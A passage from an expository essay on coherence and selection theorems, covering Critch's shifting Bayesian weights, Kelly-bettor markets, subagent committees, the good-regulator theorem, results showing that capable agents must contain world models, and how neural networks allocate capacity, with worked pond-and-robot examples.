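w₁P₁(*h*)E₁[U₁ | *h*] + w₂P₂(*h*)E₂[U₂ | *h*].

Here P₁(*h*) is the probability that the first party assigned to the observations in *h*, given the machine's actions, and E₁[U₁ | *h*] is that party's expected utility after *h*. The second party's terms are defined the same way.

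The machine can choose at random between policies before it starts, so the attainable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set. By the usual hyperplane argument, an efficient policy then maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights. Each party's expected utility is a sum over the histories that might occur, and each history contributes its probability times the expected utility that follows it. What the machine does after one history doesn't affect the contributions of the others, so an optimal policy can maximise each history's contribution separately, which gives the formula.

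After a history *h*, the machine acts as if the parties' weights were in the ratio w₁P₁(*h*) to w₂P₂(*h*). Suppose the colony's parts start with equal weights and the pond dries up. A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. If the pond stays wet, the weights become 1/4 and 3/4. These weights match the parts' shares of the sugar in each state in the earlier logarithmic example. If the parts treat the seasons as independent, ten dry seasons in a row raise A's weight above 99.9%.

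This is Bayes' rule, with the initial weights in place of a prior. When the parties share beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

Critch uses an example about a cake to show how fixed weights can leave people worse off. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to their robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the cake when it looks red and Bob the cake when it looks green, each expects 27. A robot that always gave their utilities equal weight would halve the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30, and each would expect only 20. Critch proves that every choice of fixed weights is worse than the color-based policy for at least one of them. If the weights can shift, Alice's utility gets a weight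 of 0.9 when the cake looks red, so giving her the whole cake scores 27 and halving it scores 20.

The joint policy is also optimal for a single imaginary agent that is unsure which party is right about both the world and what is worth pursuing. An observer could call the shifting weights this agent's beliefs, but Critch describes the variable these beliefs concern as a fiction. The weights reflect the terms of a bet, and neither party thinks that a red cake is evidence that Alice's wishes matter more.

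Efficiency doesn't make the bet fair, since a policy that serves only one party is efficient too. Critch also lists practical problems, such as parties who misreport their beliefs or would learn from each other if they shared their evidence. In *Complete Class*, Demski compares the theorem with futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal that people should vote on goals and bet money on facts. In Critch's scheme, people instead bet their influence over the goals, which Demski considers harsh as a system of government.

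### Markets and representative agents

Economists say that a market has a representative agent if a single utility maximiser would make the same choices as the market as a whole. Markets generally don't have one, because their behaviour depends on who owns what. Suppose Alice and Bob, who had opposite tastes for peppers and mushrooms in the earlier example, own 60 of each between them. A mushroom is worth about half a pepper if Alice owns nearly everything, and about two peppers if Bob does. A utility function that depended only on the totals would give the same rate in both cases. Trading with outsiders can shift wealth from Alice to Bob, so the market could return to the same totals with different prices.

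A market of Kelly bettors is an exception. A Kelly bettor bets to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) prove that when such bettors trade tickets that pay 1 if an event happens, the market price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by their wealth.

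The colony's two parts were bettors of this kind. Each had half the wealth, and the price was 0.6. A bettor whose probability *p* is above the price *q* spends a fraction (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of their wealth on tickets. A therefore spends half its wealth, or 0.25, and buys about 0.417 tickets. B takes the other side and stakes a third of its wealth, or about 0.167. If the event happens, A has 0.25 + 0.417 = 0.667 and B has 0.333. In general, the event multiplies each bettor's wealth by their probability divided by the price, which is how Bayes' rule would update the probability that this bettor is right. If the next event is of the same kind and the bettors haven't changed their minds, the price rises to 0.667.

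This market still has an internal state, the distribution of wealth, but that state changes exactly as a Bayesian's beliefs would. At any moment, the market trades like one Kelly bettor with the combined wealth and the average probability. Critch's weights follow Bayes' rule for other utility functions too, but with logarithmic utility they equal shares of wealth, which an observer can measure.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors who started with equal wealth, each with a fixed probability for an event, drawn at random between 0 and 1. After the event happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth across these probabilities closely matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started with a uniform prior and seen the same results. The market learned even though no individual bettor did, because wealth moved to the bettors who predicted well.

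They also prove a bound that holds for any sequence of events. A forecaster's score is the sum of −ln(probability given to what happened) over all the events, so lower is better. The market's score is never more than ln(1/*w*) above that of any bettor who started with a share *w* of the wealth, because the bettor's final share is *w* multiplied by *e* to the power of the market's score minus the bettor's, and no share can exceed 1. With 100 equal bettors, the market's score is therefore at most about 4.6 above the best bettor's, however long the betting lasts.

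Whether the market behaves like a Bayesian depends on how much people bet. Many real gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. When the simulated bettors staked a fifth of it, the price stayed volatile and weighted recent events more than old ones, so an observer could no longer treat the market as a Bayesian estimating a fixed frequency.

### Committees of subagents

If a market can avoid wasting resources without having a utility function, perhaps other systems can too. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) argues that a committee is often a better model of such systems than a single maximiser. Its example is an agent that prefers either pepperoni or mushroom on its pizza to no topping, but won't swap one topping for the other. Nobody can exploit this agent through a cycle of trades, yet its preferences have the kind of gap discussed earlier. It behaves like a committee in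 which one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushroom, and any change needs both votes.

Wentworth explains that any preferences over finitely many options fit some committee of this kind, as long as they contain no cycles. The argument also covers systems with an internal state. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Treating "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as separate states removes the apparent inconsistency. The person can't move directly between these two states, so they have no preference between them, which a committee can represent as disagreement among its members. In a market, the internal state is the distribution of wealth, and the traders would never agree to a change that simply made one of them poorer.

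This version of the argument contains no probabilities. Wentworth conjectured that, under uncertainty, an efficient system with an internal state would be equivalent to a committee of Bayesian maximisers, but he called this "a wide-open problem". Critch's theorem doesn't settle it, because it starts with two Bayesian parties and derives their joint policy. A proof of the conjecture would have to derive the parties from the system's behaviour, and even then it would show only that the system behaves as if it were a committee.

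In the dialogue about peppers and mushrooms, Soares replied that capable committee members wouldn't stay deadlocked. Suppose Alice and Bob will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes any offer that would lose them money, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, both are far better off on average, even if they can't pay each other afterwards. A group that takes all such gains ends up acting like a single maximiser whose preferences cover who gets what as well as the totals. There are many ways to divide the gains, so the members' utility functions don't determine which maximiser the group becomes. Soares suggested that the members' views of what is fair would have to settle that.

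Wentworth accepted much of this. *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 post by him and a co-author, sketches how the members of a committee could merge. In its example, John's utilities are 2 for mushroom pizza, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy, and David's are 1, 2 and 3 in the same order. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

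Suppose that a quarter of the time they have mushroom and can switch to anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, David's expected utility would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. The contract can avoid this loss if John always gives up his veto but David gives up his only with probability 1/3. They then get anchovy three quarters of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. John's expected utility rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75. The post argues that a committee can keep making such gains until its preferences fit a utility function.

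This argument is presented as an intuitive one, not a full proof. It assumes that John and David agree about how often each offer will come. If they disagree, they may not find probabilities that suit them both, although they could also gain by betting with each other. By Critch's theorem, an efficient contract would then generally shift weight towards whoever predicted the offers better, so the merged agent would not have an ordinary prior and a fixed utility function.

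The argument also assumes that something arranges the contract, which could be the members themselves, a designer or natural selection. Wentworth still doubted that a system made of weak subagents would merge in this way as it became more intelligent. According to the post, if economists who deny that human markets have a representative agent are right, traders are missing gains, and someone could earn money by designing contracts to capture them.

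### Gains that rest on disagreement

Critch's theorem and the impossibility results assume that a trade is an improvement if everyone involved expects to gain. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) doubt this when people expect to gain only because they disagree about the facts. They compare two trades. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann thinks the price of oil will probably pass $100 and Bill thinks it probably won't, so they bet a dollar on it. The two trades are mathematically identical, but only the bet requires someone to be wrong about the facts.

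They propose counting a change as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it and would still prefer it under a single shared probability distribution. The distribution needn't be anyone's actual belief. The oil bet fails this test because Ann gains only if the probability is above one half and Bill only if it is below.

Ordinary risk-sharing passes the test. Suppose Agnes is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed, and Barry, who puts the chance at 30%, invests $1 million for half the profit. He gains $4.5 million if it succeeds and loses his million if it fails, so he expects to gain at any probability of success above about 18%. Agnes risks nothing, so she expects to gain at any probability above zero. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still expect to gain if they agreed on any probability above about 18%.

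*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) considers a stricter test, which requires each person to think that everyone gains. It would reject a deal in which Ada must work 16 hours a day for three years on a company that her investor expects to fail, if he thinks she is making a mistake. The first test accepts the deal because both would gain if Ada's optimism were correct.

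By the first test, the colony's trade in sugar was not an improvement. Each part began with half a unit in each state. With logarithmic utility, A prefers its new holdings only if the probability of a dry pond is above about 0.71, and B only if it is below 0.5. If the true probability lies between these values, the trade made both parts worse off.

Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) prove in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* that if risk-averse people with different beliefs share goods efficiently according to those beliefs, the allocation is not efficient under any single true distribution. But they point out that the ordinary standard is hard to replace. Nobody knows the true distribution, and changes from one allocation to a second and from the second to a third can both pass the no-betting test while a change from the first to the third fails it.

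An observer therefore has to know which probabilities define efficiency. If the colony's sugar is divided efficiently according to what each part expects, the parts may disagree, and the colony as a whole need not have a prior. If natural selection has instead divided it efficiently according to how often the pond actually dries up, the result by Blume and colleagues implies that risk-averse parts will share sugar as if they had the same beliefs.

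## From good performance to an internal model

Neither Wald's theorem nor the common-price theorem determines how a system works internally. Suppose one cell has a molecular switch that turns enzyme production on when the signal indicates sugar and off when it doesn't. A second cell stores a 10% prior for sugar, applies Bayes' rule to each signal, and makes the enzyme if the resulting probability exceeds 1/4. With this prior, the second cell also follows its signal, so the two cells have the same range of implied priors. But the first cell is only a lookup table with two entries, and nothing in it represents how common sugar is.

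Implied prices have the same limitation, because an observer can calculate a common trade-off rate that no part of the system calculates or stores.

A selection theorem describes what structure or behaviour a selection process, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, will favour. Wentworth, who proposed looking for such theorems, counts the results of Wald, de Finetti and Savage as examples. If one strategy dominates another and the selection process can find it, selection should eventually replace the dominated strategy with it. The surviving strategies will then behave like Bayesian maximisers. The result about Kelly bettors is a more literal example of selection, because these bettors come to hold most of the wealth whether or not they have a good reason to bet as they do.

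Wentworth calls these coherence results and thinks they have assumptions that are easy to overlook. They assume that the agent deals with its environment only through a specified set of bets. They usually also assume that some resource works like money and that the agent has no internal state that affects which bets it accepts, though markets and committees do have such states. The results fit financial trading best. To apply them to a bacterium, someone has to decide what counts as a bet and what counts as money. Even then, the results connect the Bayesian description to the bacterium only through its behaviour.

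Proving more about a system's internal structure requires further premises. Wentworth's theorem assumes that the system's memory is limited, and later theorems assume that the system succeeds at a wide range of tasks.

### A memory with no room to spare

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that they proved much less. They assumed a regulator that can see the system's state perfectly, and showed that the simplest regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible respond to each state in a fixed way. They counted any such fixed response as a model, so a regulator that merely copied the system's state to its output could qualify.

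Wentworth's replacement, which he calls the Gooder Regulator theorem, adds a gap in time between learning and acting. The regulator first receives some information *X* about the state of the world *S*. It stores a summary *M* and loses the rest. Later it receives further information *Y*, which determines the task, and it chooses an action using only *M* and *Y*. The payoff depends on the action, the task and the state, but not directly on *X*. The theorem assumes that:

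- the regulator's choices maximise expected payoff;
- *M* contains as little information as this allows;
- whenever two values of *X* lead to different posteriors (probability distributions over *S* after the observation), the best action differs in at least one possible task.

It follows that two values of *X* produce the same *M* exactly when they lead to the same posterior.

The proof is short if there is only one best strategy, as Wentworth assumes for simplicity. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the best strategy in every later task is the same after either one, so a memory that distinguished them would hold unnecessary information. If the posteriors differ, some later task calls for different actions, and a memory that merged the two observations would sometimes lead to a worse choice.

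Suppose a cell that starts with even odds of sugar takes two readings in the evening, each 80% accurate. Two positive readings raise the probability of sugar to 94%, one of each leaves it at 50%, and two negative readings lower it to 6%. In the morning the cell learns the payoffs for making the enzyme. On some days the payoff is 6 if there is sugar and −2 if there isn't, so the cell should make the enzyme if the probability of sugar is above 1/4. On other days the payoffs are 2 and −6, and the probability has to be above 3/4. The cell then needs exactly three memory states, because it should make the enzyme on either kind of day after two positive readings, only on the first kind after mixed readings, and on neither after two negative readings. A fourth state that recorded which of two mixed readings came first would not improve its decisions. If every day were of the first kind, two states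 would be enough.

This claim is about a physical part of the cell, and Wald's theorem cannot provide claims of that kind. But the memory need not contain anything that looks like a probability, since its three states could be three shapes of one molecule. If the readings were 90% accurate, the posteriors would be 99%, 50% and 1%, and the cell could use the same three shapes in the same way. So the memory has to group observations as the posterior does, but the groups alone don't determine the posterior's numbers. An observer could recover those numbers from the memory together with the cell's choices, if the morning's task could set the threshold at many levels between 0 and 1. The cell could also choose its action with a lookup table, which would need only six entries for three memory states and two kinds of day.

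The requirement that memory be minimal matters as much as the variety of tasks. A cell with spare memory could store both of its raw readings and wait until morning to work out what to do. Wentworth expects the theorem to apply to most kinds of neural network, but one would first have to decide which part of the network is the memory and which inputs belong to each round. Real systems are also unlikely to be exactly optimal or to have exactly the smallest sufficient memory.

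*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* repairs Conant and Ashby's idea differently, by placing the model in an observer's interpretation of the agent. This removes the need to identify a separate memory, but it also gives up the claim that makes Wentworth's theorem interesting here.

### Adapting to changes in the world

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it can make good decisions after the world changes, without practice in the new conditions.

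Richens and Everitt model the world as a network of variables, some of which cause others. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, which doesn't affect any of them. Its payoff depends on the decision and the variables. An experimenter can make a "local" change, which sets or alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, or choose at random among such changes. The agent knows which change or random mixture is in force. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such problems, the agent's optimal decisions under all these mixtures determine the structure and probabilities of the causal network behind the payoff, including variables the agent never observes.

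The proof adjusts the mixtures until the agent's decision switches. Suppose a cell without a sensor makes the enzyme whenever sugar has a probability above 1/4. The experimenter adds sugar with probability *r* and otherwise leaves the pond alone. If sugar is naturally present with probability *p*, its probability is now *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*. If the cell starts making the enzyme when *r* passes 1/6, then 1/6 + 5*p*/6 = 1/4, so *p* is 10%.

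The same method shows which way causation runs. Suppose ponds with algae more often have sugar, and the experimenter puts algae in every pond. If algae produce sugar, the probability of sugar might rise to 40%, and the cell would make the enzyme without any added sugar. The experimenter would have to remove the sugar with a probability of 37.5% to lower the probability of sugar to 1/4. If algae grow where there is already sugar, adding them doesn't change the probability of sugar, and the switch stays at *r* = 1/6. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains how to extend this reasoning from the direct causes of the payoff to the causes of those causes.

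The exceptions allowed by "almost all" are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but not its average. The agent doesn't have to be optimal. If its expected payoff is always within a small amount of the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to that amount, though the observer may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions, so the ability to adapt and the causal model carry equivalent information.

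This requirement is demanding because the agent has to cope with every local change to every relevant variable, including many that no real cell would meet. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes have learned less complete models, but they don't prove how much less complete. They also assume that the agent's decisions don't affect the world, although they think this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

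### Pursuing many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) let the agent's actions affect the world, and they vary the goal instead of the world. The world has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A transition model gives the probability of moving to each possible next state, for every state and action. Anyone who has one can simulate the world.

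A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that an observer who can look up the agent's choices for different goals can estimate every transition probability *P* with an error of at most

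√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is 30%, the depth is 101 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. Even with a failure rate of 50%, an agent that can handle goals of depth 1,001 reveals the same probability to within about 3 points.

A cell can't take instructions, but a robot in the same pond could. When the robot swims from the bank towards a buoy, it arrives 30% of the time, and otherwise the current takes it elsewhere. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can flash a green light and then make ten attempts, of which at most *r* may succeed, or flash a red light and then make ten attempts, of which more than *r* must succeed. The robot can always get back to the bank for another attempt, so its best chance of achieving either alternative is the probability of getting the required number of successes in ten attempts.

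For *r* = 2, the chances are 38% for green and 62% for red. For *r* = 3, they are 65% and 35%. So a robot that makes the best choice switches from red to green when *r* reaches 3. The observer, who doesn't know the 30% figure, can infer from the switch that the probability of reaching the buoy is between about 26% and 36%. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide. A robot with a 10% failure rate would have to make the same choices here, because it can choose the worse colour only if that colour's chance is at least 90% of the other's.

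The robot has to flash one of its lights before its first attempt, so it can't find out beforehand how often it succeeds. It therefore can't rely on the world in the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, when he argued that an intelligent agent needs no internal representations because the world is its own best model.

An agent doesn't need a transition model to pursue goals that are only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all such goals even if its choices put no useful bound on any single transition probability. If a robot always picks the action most likely to reach the buoy, we can infer which action is best, but not whether that action works 90% of the time or 9%. Even agents that plan far ahead don't have to know much about rare transitions, because the permitted error in a rare transition's probability can be larger than the probability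 itself.

The theorem's weak point is that it uses the agent's worst failure rate on any goal up to the given depth. An agent that is excellent at most goals but always fails at one has a failure rate of 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and all of them failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly as the formula predicts when the agents could handle deeper goals.

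The prior implied by Wald's theorem can be badly wrong about the world, but the transition model recovered here has to be approximately right, because the robot succeeds. Since the method relies on that success, it can also miss beliefs. If the robot had an accurate model but planned badly, it would fail at many goals and the observer might recover little. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent has to do well only by the standards of its own model. The procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is true. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can help measure beliefs but cannot show that the agent has any.

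An agent also needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals in one world than to adapt to many changes in it. Suppose algae and sugar are both part of the pond's current state. A transition model gives the chance of each combination of the two at the next step, which is enough for planning. But in general it doesn't determine whether the algae produce the sugar or the sugar feeds the algae.

### Simpler goals and murkier water

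Two follow-ups from 2026 relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that randomise. The failure rate then has to be below 50%, because at 50% an agent could choose between red and green by tossing a coin every time, and we would learn nothing from its choices.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The ten-attempt goal is complicated because it lists every order in which the successes and failures could occur. Cifuentes instead uses goals with only two alternatives, such as "succeed at the next attempt" or "fail at the next *s* attempts". The robot has a 30% chance of succeeding at the next attempt, a 34% chance of failing three times in a row and a 24% chance of failing four times in a row. A robot that makes the best choices therefore prefers the failure alternative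 when *s* = 3 and the success alternative when *s* = 4. From these two choices, we can infer that the probability of reaching the buoy is between about 28% and 32%. For a deterministic agent, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original bound.

A further extension covers agents that cannot fully see where they are. Cifuentes finds this result "somewhat counterintuitive", since it holds even if every state looks the same. Suppose the pond is so murky that the robot sees nothing. It can still do as well as possible by choosing the right light and then moving at random forever, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually make the required attempts by accident. It might achieve its goal without ever knowing it. As Cifuentes explains, such an agent only has to understand the arithmetic for deciding which alternative is more likely. If the goals were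 about what the robot observes instead of where it is, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

This also suggests a criticism of the original theorem, whose tests are close to direct questions about probabilities. A robot that passes them has information about how often each swim succeeds, but it may be unable to plan a route or recognise where it is. The formal definition of a "general agent" requires success at all goals up to some depth, so the term is fair under that definition. But the proof uses only a narrow set of bets, and an agent that succeeded only at those would not be general in the ordinary sense.

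In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav take another approach to hidden states. They assume that an observer can repeatedly reset the agent's situation and test it again after the same history. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. Approximate resets add only a small error and greatly reduce the number of trials the observer needs.

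### Bets and average regret

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the requirement that an agent do well at every goal. The agent only needs low average regret over many tasks, where its regret on a task is the fraction of the best possible chance of success that it gives up.

The central step concerns a single bet. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the robot can bet for or against it. Betting for it wins 80% of the time. If the robot bets against it with probability *w*, it wins with probability

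0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.2*w* = 0.8 − 0.6*w*.

Its regret is 0.6*w*/0.8 = 0.75*w*. So if its regret on this bet is at most 3%, it bets on the wrong side at most 4% of the time. In general, if the chance of the event differs from one half by *m*, then

regret = *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*).

When the chance is 52%, *m* is 0.02 and the regret is only about 0.077*w*. A robot with a regret of 3% could then choose the wrong side 39% of the time, and even a robot that always chose wrongly would have a regret below 8%. Low regret therefore hardly restricts an agent's bets unless the odds clearly favor one side.

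Similar reasoning applies to the average regret over many bets. Suppose the average regret is 3%, and in half of the bets the event has a chance of at least 80% or at most 20%. In those bets, the robot can choose the wrong side at most 0.03/(0.5 × 0.75) = 8% of the time on average.

When the robot can see its state, Nayebi applies this to bets like the red and green ones and recovers a transition model. The guarantee is loose. With 400 attempts per bet and an average regret of 3%, it limits the average error only to about 13 percentage points, plus a small correction. Nayebi notes that sharper inequalities would tighten it. Like Richens and Everitt's results, it covers what would happen if someone changed an action, but it doesn't cover what would have happened if the robot had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose two buttons each light a lamp half the time. A hidden coin might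 decide whether the lamp works, or it might decide which button works. The probabilities are the same either way, but if the first button has just lit the lamp, the second would also have lit it only if the coin decides whether the lamp works.

When the robot can't see its state, Nayebi's bets are about future observations, such as whether it will see light if it swims left twice. A robot with low average regret must usually bet on the more likely outcome when the odds are clear. But bets at even stakes may not determine the probabilities. In Nayebi's example, a hidden event could have any probability above one half. The best answer to every such bet is the same whether that probability is 60% or 90%, so even a perfect betting record can't distinguish them. For the same reason, a wide range of priors fit the behavior of the cell that follows its signal.

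Nayebi's solution resembles the old method of comparing rain with a draw from an urn. The observer gives the robot *K* choices, each between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. These chances are evenly spaced, and the observer estimates the event's probability as the fraction of choices in which the robot bets on the event. If the probability is 60% and ten lotteries have chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a perfect robot prefers the event to the first six. Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of these estimates is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4*K*²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points. An average regret of 1% raises this limit to 15 points.

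### What memory has to keep apart

Nayebi's memory theorem comes closest to a claim about the inside of an ordinary, imperfect system. Suppose the robot is in dark water, and its last observation is the same whether it drifted in from the north or the south. Swimming left has an 80% chance of leading to light if the robot came from the north, and a 20% chance if it came from the south. A robot whose memory is in the same state in both cases must bet the same way in both. If it always bets on light, its regret is zero after arriving from the north and 75% after arriving from the south, for an average of 37.5%. Betting against light, or tossing a coin, gives the same average.

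If situations like this make up a tenth of the tests, a robot whose memory ignores the direction of arrival has an average regret of at least 3.75%. A robot with a lower average must therefore have a memory that differs with the direction of arrival in at least some of these cases. This is true however an observer interprets the robot. The robot can respond to the past only through something that the past has changed, and the theorem gives a minimum for how much must change.

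Nayebi's lower limit on memory thus applies even to agents that make some errors, whereas Wentworth's theorem describes the smallest memory that an optimal system can have. Nayebi also combines the two ideas. If two agents' average regret approaches zero on the same tests, and neither agent's memory stores distinctions that those tests don't require, then each agent's memory state determines the other's, so one memory is a relabelled version of the other, whatever the agents are made of.

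Nayebi extends the result to changing conditions, such as a pond that alternates between safe and dangerous periods. If the best bet reverses between periods and the latest observation doesn't reveal the current period, a capable agent has to keep track of it. Nayebi compares such variables to moods or emotions, because they persist and can affect behaviour across many tasks. The theorem requires only that the agent's memory differ between the two periods whenever the difference matters to the tests. An agent might meet this requirement by keeping a separate record for each task, without having a general "mood".

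None of these results shows that an agent must keep distinctions that its tasks never test. A bacterium that uses its memory of sugar for one decision may need only two memory states. So whether *E. coli* has a world model would depend partly on how many different decisions use the same stored information.

### What the observer recovers and what the system stores

The lookup-table objection still applies to the two results by Richens and his colleagues. A table that listed the right colour for every goal would pass all the tests, and the observer could recover the transition model from it just as easily. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not establish that an agent uses its world model to plan, or settle what the agent knows in a deeper sense. They note that an agent's choices depend on its internal activity, so any information an observer can extract from the choices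 must also be present inside the agent. That rules out an agent with no information about the world, but it doesn't show that any part of the agent represents a particular probability.

The table's plausibility depends on its size. The world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. If the observer tests each combination with 50 attempts, *r* has 50 informative values per combination, so the table needs 100,000 entries. But for a perfect agent, all the entries for one combination follow from the value of *r* at which the answer switches, so the agent could replace the table with 2,000 switching points. Dividing each by 50 gives the corresponding transition probability to within about two percentage points, so the shorter list is a transition model in different units.

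An agent with enough memory for the table has no need to shorten it. An agent could also keep a record of its past swims and, whenever someone gave it a goal, count the successes to calculate the probabilities instead of storing them in advance. Pressure to save memory favours the 2,000 numbers over both the table and the record, provided that the record is long. This pressure makes it more likely that the information an observer can recover from the agent's behaviour exists inside the agent in a form that resembles a model.

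## Whether training allocates capacity efficiently

A neural network can run short of several things, including memory. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which set the strength of connections between simple units called neurons. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on its training data. The network's capacity is whatever limits how much it can learn, such as its number of neurons.

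Wentworth wrote *What's A "Market"?* with biology and machine learning in mind more than economies. Applied to a trained network, the common-price theorem suggests this argument:

1. Training pushes a network towards efficient use of its limited capacity.
2. Efficient use equalises the marginal returns to capacity across the network's parts.
3. Equal marginal returns define one set of implied prices.
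4. Those prices amount to a coherent model of the world.

johnswentworth comes close to (4) in a discussion of his post on selection theorems. He compares coherence theorems to inferring probabilities from option prices, except that the prices come from the trade-offs an agent accepts.

### The allocation rule

Suppose a network has several tasks. Task *i* makes up a share fᵢ of the training data, and the network's average loss on it is Lᵢ(cᵢ) if it devotes capacity cᵢ to it. An efficient network minimises

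f₁L₁(c₁) + … + fₖLₖ(cₖ)

for a fixed total capacity. By Lagrange's method, there is then a single number λ such that, for every task that gets some capacity,

fᵢ × (marginal fall in Lᵢ) = λ.

If the loss on each task is aᵢ/cᵢ, where aᵢ measures the task's difficulty and cᵢ is its capacity, then adding capacity reduces the loss at a rate of aᵢ/cᵢ². The condition becomes fᵢaᵢ/cᵢ² = λ, so cᵢ is proportional to √(fᵢaᵢ).

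Suppose a network with 30 neurons predicts sugar levels in ponds, and 80% of its training data comes from dry seasons and 20% from wet ones. If predicting sugar levels has a difficulty of 100 in both seasons, the efficient ratio of dry-season to wet-season neurons is √0.8 to √0.2, or 2 to 1, which means 20 neurons for dry seasons and 10 for wet ones.

| Division of neurons (dry, wet) | Loss on dry seasons | Loss on wet seasons | Overall loss | Return to one more dry-season neuron | Return to one more wet-season neuron |
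|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (15, 15) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| In proportion to frequency (24, 6) | 4.17 | 16.67 | 6.67 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Efficient (20, 10) | 5 | 10 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

(The returns are marginal rates.)

An observer who sees 20 neurons on one task and 10 on the other can infer that fᵢaᵢ is four times as large for the first task. But this might be because dry seasons are four times as common, or because they are equally common and four times as hard to predict. The inference also depends on the loss curve. If losses fell as 1/c² instead of 1/c, the same allocation would imply a ratio of 8 to 1.

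An observer who can measure the loss curves can infer more. At the efficient division, one neuron's worth of capacity changes the dry-season loss by 0.25 and the wet-season loss by 1, so the network accepts 4 units of wet-season loss to avoid one unit of dry-season loss. If errors in both seasons counted equally in training, the observer could infer the frequencies, 80% and 20%, from this rate. But the rate would be the same if the trainer had used equal amounts of data and counted dry-season errors four times as heavily. The observer can therefore recover only the product of frequency and stakes, as with the cell's implied prior.

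### Experiments with small networks

In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) found roughly this loss curve in practice. They trained networks with one layer of 1,000 neurons to compute *x*² from *x*, and penalized large parameters, which left many neurons unused. When they weighted errors more heavily relative to the penalty, the networks used more neurons, and the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the number in use.

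Song and colleagues then trained networks to square two numbers at once, weighting the two errors differently. The ratio of neurons between the tasks depended on the weights but stayed constant as the total number in use grew. They point out that a network minimising a/n₁ + b/n₂ for a fixed total would behave this way, following the rule derived above. But a network that divided its neurons in proportion to the weights would also keep a constant ratio, and in the pond example that division is no better than an even split. So the constant ratio is weak evidence of efficiency.

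Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study how a network divides its neurons among features, which are properties of the input such as the presence of salt. The network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. Three neurons allow only three perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than three features has to let some overlap, and those features interfere with each other. Researchers call this superposition. If wᵢ is the vector for feature *i*, its capacity is

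Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / [(wᵢ · w₁)² + … + (wᵢ · wₖ)²].

A feature's capacity is 1 if its vector is perpendicular to all the others. Two features with equal and opposite vectors each have capacity 1/2 if those vectors are perpendicular to all the rest. The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of neurons.

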